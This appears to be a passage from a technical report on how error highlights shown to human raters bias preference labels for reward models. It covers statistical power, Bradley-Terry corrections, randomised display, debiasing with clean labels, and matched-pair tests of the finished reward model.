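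The correlation is hard to know in advance. Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005), in *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, warn that underestimating it can leave a study seriously short of power. If the correlation were 0.10 instead of 0.05, 325 judgements per arm would give only about a 63% chance of detecting the drop. The analysis must also account for the correlation. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* explains that ignoring such groupings leaves the estimated effect unbiased but can make it look too certain. It cites an earlier review in which only four of 38 medical trials with grouped data had handled this correctly.

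Showing that highlights cause a drop 15 points larger for skilled raters than for other raters takes about four times as many judgements in total as showing a 15-point drop overall. A small team should probably focus on measuring the overall drop on unmarked errors well and treat the split by skill as exploratory.

### Estimating the tilt

The ordinary comparisons show how much the highlights shift preferences. In the example with equally serious errors, raters choose the response with the reasoning error 63.5% of the time with highlights and 50% without. With 1,000 comparisons in each group, the estimated tilt would be 13.5 percentage points, give or take about 4.3.

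In practice, the developer doesn't know which kinds of error each response contains, but does know where the highlighter put its marks. In pairs where the highlighter marked only response X, raters choose response Y 72.5% of the time when they see the mark and 50% when it is hidden. The difference measures how much the mark influenced raters, but not whether it improved their judgments. To find that out, the developer needs experts who haven't seen the marks to judge a random sample of the same pairs.

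If only 80% of the labels had highlights, the shift in the whole dataset would be 0.8 × 13.5, or 10.8 points. A developer who has estimated the tilt from the random sample can subtract those 10.8 points from the overall share for Y. This correction can't fix individual labels, and it applies only to the same highlighter, similar raters and similar comparisons.

### Adding the marks to the Bradley-Terry model

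To correct a reward model, the developer can include the displayed marks in the formula that predicts each choice:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B) − g[m(A) − m(B)])

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), m(A) and m(B) count the marks on display, and g is the penalty that raters apply per mark. If the tool hid the marks, both counts are zero. The developer estimates g along with the scores, then drops the last term and uses only r to score new responses.

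In the example, reviewers split evenly between X and Y when the mark on X is hidden, so r(Y) − r(X) is zero. When the mark is shown, they choose Y 72.5% of the time, so g = ln(0.725/0.275), or about 0.97. The mark explains the whole shift, so these choices give no basis for training the reward model to prefer reasoning errors to factual ones.

Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two models, uses this method to adjust for style. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes extra terms for features such as length, which let the site estimate what people would prefer if all answers had the same style. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) compares such comparison-specific terms to home advantage in sport.

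A term like this can take many votes to estimate. *RSI Arena* (2026), which also rates models from people's votes, estimated a length coefficient of 0.17 from 795 votes, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.37. Another 1,096 votes gave 0.39, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.56. Ratings corrected this way still don't necessarily measure quality, as *What Wins a Vote?* warns about its own.

### Why the display must vary at random

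If the tool always shows the marks, the labels can't show whether reviewers chose against a response because it was bad or because it was marked. Adding 1 to g and adding 1 to each response's score for every mark on it leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, because the two changes cancel. If the tool sometimes hides the marks on the same responses, the original and changed values predict different choices.

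Search engines have a similar problem, since people click on the top results partly because of their position. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, studied models that add a score for relevance to a score for position, then drop the position score when ranking. In their simulations, a model with a separate relevance score for every document could recover the effect of position when the order was partly random, but not when each document always appeared in the same place.

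Without randomisation, a developer could compare pairs of similar responses where the highlighter happened to mark only one. Hager and colleagues show that this approach can work for search results, but close matches become rarer as items are described in more detail, and long answers rarely have any.

The highlighter may also have information that the reward model lacks. If it searches the web and marks a false date that the reward model can't check, raters may reject the response partly because they recognise the error themselves. The estimate of g would then include the effect of their own judgement and be too high. Adding a term for all the marks the highlighter made, whether or not the tool showed them, corrects this. That term accounts for the difference in quality, and because the marks are shown at random, g measures only the effect of showing them.

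### What the mark term misses

The corrected formula can't make up for raters paying less attention to unmarked errors. Suppose raters compare a clean response with one that contains an unmarked reasoning error. With the highlighter off, they catch the error 50% of the time and pick the clean response 75% of the time. With it on, those figures fall to 35% and 67.5%. Neither response has a mark, so the last term is zero in both cases, and the estimated score gap falls from 1.10 to 0.73 as if raters' preference had really weakened.

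The developer could also let the score gap shrink by some factor whenever the highlighter is on. In this example the factor would be about two thirds, and the random display would let the developer estimate it. But a single factor assumes that raters lose the same amount of attention for every kind of error, and the developer would have to confirm this with the audit's planted items.

The correction also removes some of the highlights' benefit. If the highlighter marks the reasoning error, raters catch it 80% of the time and pick the clean response 90% of the time, a gap of 2.20. Subtracting the estimated penalty of 0.97 leaves 1.23, close to the 1.10 from raters without highlights. The method estimates what people would have preferred without the marks, so it also reproduces their failure to notice errors. The correction is most attractive when many marks are false or nearly all of them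 fall on one kind of error. When the marks are mostly right and cover the important errors evenly, correcting for them could make the labels worse.

### Combining clean and biased labels

Another approach is to use a small set of clean labels to correct a large set of biased ones. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, develop this for labels from AI judges. Training normally lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the labels. Their method first computes the loss on the AI labels. It then takes the pairs that people have labelled, gets an AI label for each of these too, and measures how much the loss changes when the AI label replaces the human one:

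corrected loss = loss on AI labels − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The weight w adjusts for differences between the responses in the two sets. To illustrate the correction with a simple percentage, suppose raters choose Y in 63.5% of 10,000 labels made with highlights. On 500 pairs judged both ways, they choose Y 64% of the time with highlights and 51% without. The estimated bias is 13 points, so the corrected share is 50.5%. Survey statisticians have used corrections of this kind since the 1970s.

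Xia and colleagues tested the method with direct preference optimisation on three tasks, using clean labels for a fifth of the data. The table shows how often the trained model's output beat a comparison text.

| Task | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Mixed labels, corrected | Clean labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
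| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction improved results on each task, but not to the level reached with clean labels. The dialogue gain of less than three points is uncertain because each of the two figures has a margin of error of about 1.9 points. The clean labels came from another AI model rather than directly from people, and that model also judged the results. The main results also don't include a model trained only on the clean fifth, the comparison a developer with some unhighlighted labels would most want.

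Human labels collected with highlights fit some of the framework's assumptions better than AI labels do. The framework requires the clean and biased sets to have the same mix of questions, and the clean set to cover the kinds of response in the biased one. A random sample labeled without highlights meets both conditions automatically, so every weight is 1 and the developer doesn't have to estimate the weights.

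Getting both labels on the same pair is harder. An AI judge can easily label any pair, but a human label with highlights takes another rater's time. The same person could judge before and after seeing the highlights, but their first answer may not be an ordinary unaided one.

Two raters also often disagree for reasons unrelated to highlights, and this can cancel the method's advantage. Suppose the choices are roughly even and raters with and without highlights agree on 70% of pairs. The difference between their labels then has a variance of about 0.30 per pair, compared with 0.25 for the unhighlighted label alone, so the corrected estimate would be less precise than one that ignored the highlighted labels. Even giving the highlighted labels the best possible weight would reduce the variance by only about 16%, equivalent to having 19% more clean labels. The paper's theory similarly implies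 that the method needs fewer clean labels when the two sources rarely disagree.

The framework also treats the clean labels as the truth. These labels show what people prefer without highlights, but people may overlook a false claim that a highlight would have revealed. For factual questions, checked answers would be a better target. The framework is therefore most useful where a developer has many highlighted labels, a small random sample with expert judgements, and evidence that the labels and judgements usually agree.

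### What to borrow from the rater-state audit

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk designed their audit to test whether distressing work leads raters to prefer immediate emotional validation. They describe a pilot study but report no results. A developer usually can't observe a rater's state, let alone assign it at random, so the audit relies on indirect signs. Highlights are much easier to study because the tool controls them.

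Some of those indirect signs would still help with old data, collected when every rater saw highlights. The paper suggests looking for sudden changes in labels around events such as a new model version or revised instructions, and the release of a new highlighter is a similar event. If the new highlighter marked many more reasoning errors and raters immediately began choosing against responses with such errors, the marks would be a plausible cause. This evidence would be weaker than that from a randomised audit, because the questions or the models being compared may have changed at the same time.

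The paper also predicts where the bias should and shouldn't appear. If distress is the cause, the trained model should become more validating in response to grief or loneliness, but not to factual questions. For highlights, the shift should be large on pairs with unequal numbers of marks and small on material the highlighter rarely marks, such as poems. A shift of the same size everywhere would suggest another cause.

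In the pilot, researchers would check automatic classifications against independent annotators before interpreting any pattern, and would discard any measure whose chance-corrected agreement was not above 0.6. A developer who uses a language model to sort errors into factual and reasoning errors should do the same, because the estimate of the tilt could depend entirely on that sorting. The paper also calls for researchers to commit to their main comparisons before collecting data, which would prevent a team from searching through subgroups until the highlights looked harmless.

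### Testing the reward model with matched pairs

Even a careful correction may leave some bias, so the developer should test the finished reward model directly. The developer starts with a correct answer and makes two flawed copies, one with a type of error the highlighter catches, such as a wrong date, and one with an equally serious error of a type it misses, such as a faulty inference. Tone, length and format should stay the same. The developer then runs the highlighter to confirm that it marks only the first copy.

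A language model can write the copies. *PAIR* (2026) gives instructions for making the reasoning subtly wrong while keeping the answer confident and natural. Rewriting can introduce other changes, so Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote each answer to add the feature they were studying, then rewrote it again to remove the feature, so that both versions had been through the same process. For the same reason, the correct answer in this test should also be a rewrite.

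The developer needs two reward models, one trained on labels collected with highlights and one on an equal number collected without them. In the earlier example, the first would score the correct answer 1.65 above the copy with the factual error but only 1.03 above the copy with the reasoning error. The second would give a gap of 1.10 for both. The developer needs the second model because a reward model may treat the two kinds of error differently for reasons unrelated to highlights. Training each model several times would show how much the gaps vary by chance.

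*DynaCF* (2026) changes surface features of a preferred response, such as its formatting or tone, and records how much the response's lead over the rejected one changes and how often the order reverses. Both measures suit this test, in which the developer would record the difference between the two gaps and how often each flawed copy outscores the correct answer. A bias can be large without reversing any order, and further training can still enlarge it.

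People who don't see the highlights should judge which of the two errors is worse. Otherwise, the developer is only guessing that they are equally serious. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs for every feature they studied, which would be a reasonable start. Experts would be better judges of errors that ordinary raters often overlook.

Planted errors may also make a reward model look better than it is. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models did worst on a test of factual accuracy when all the wrong answers contained natural mistakes rather than mistakes a model had been told to make. The developer should add real errors from the audit, even though these are harder to match. If the developer retrains the reward model on some of the pairs to remove a tilt, the next test should use new pairs, including kinds of error that the retraining didn't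 cover.
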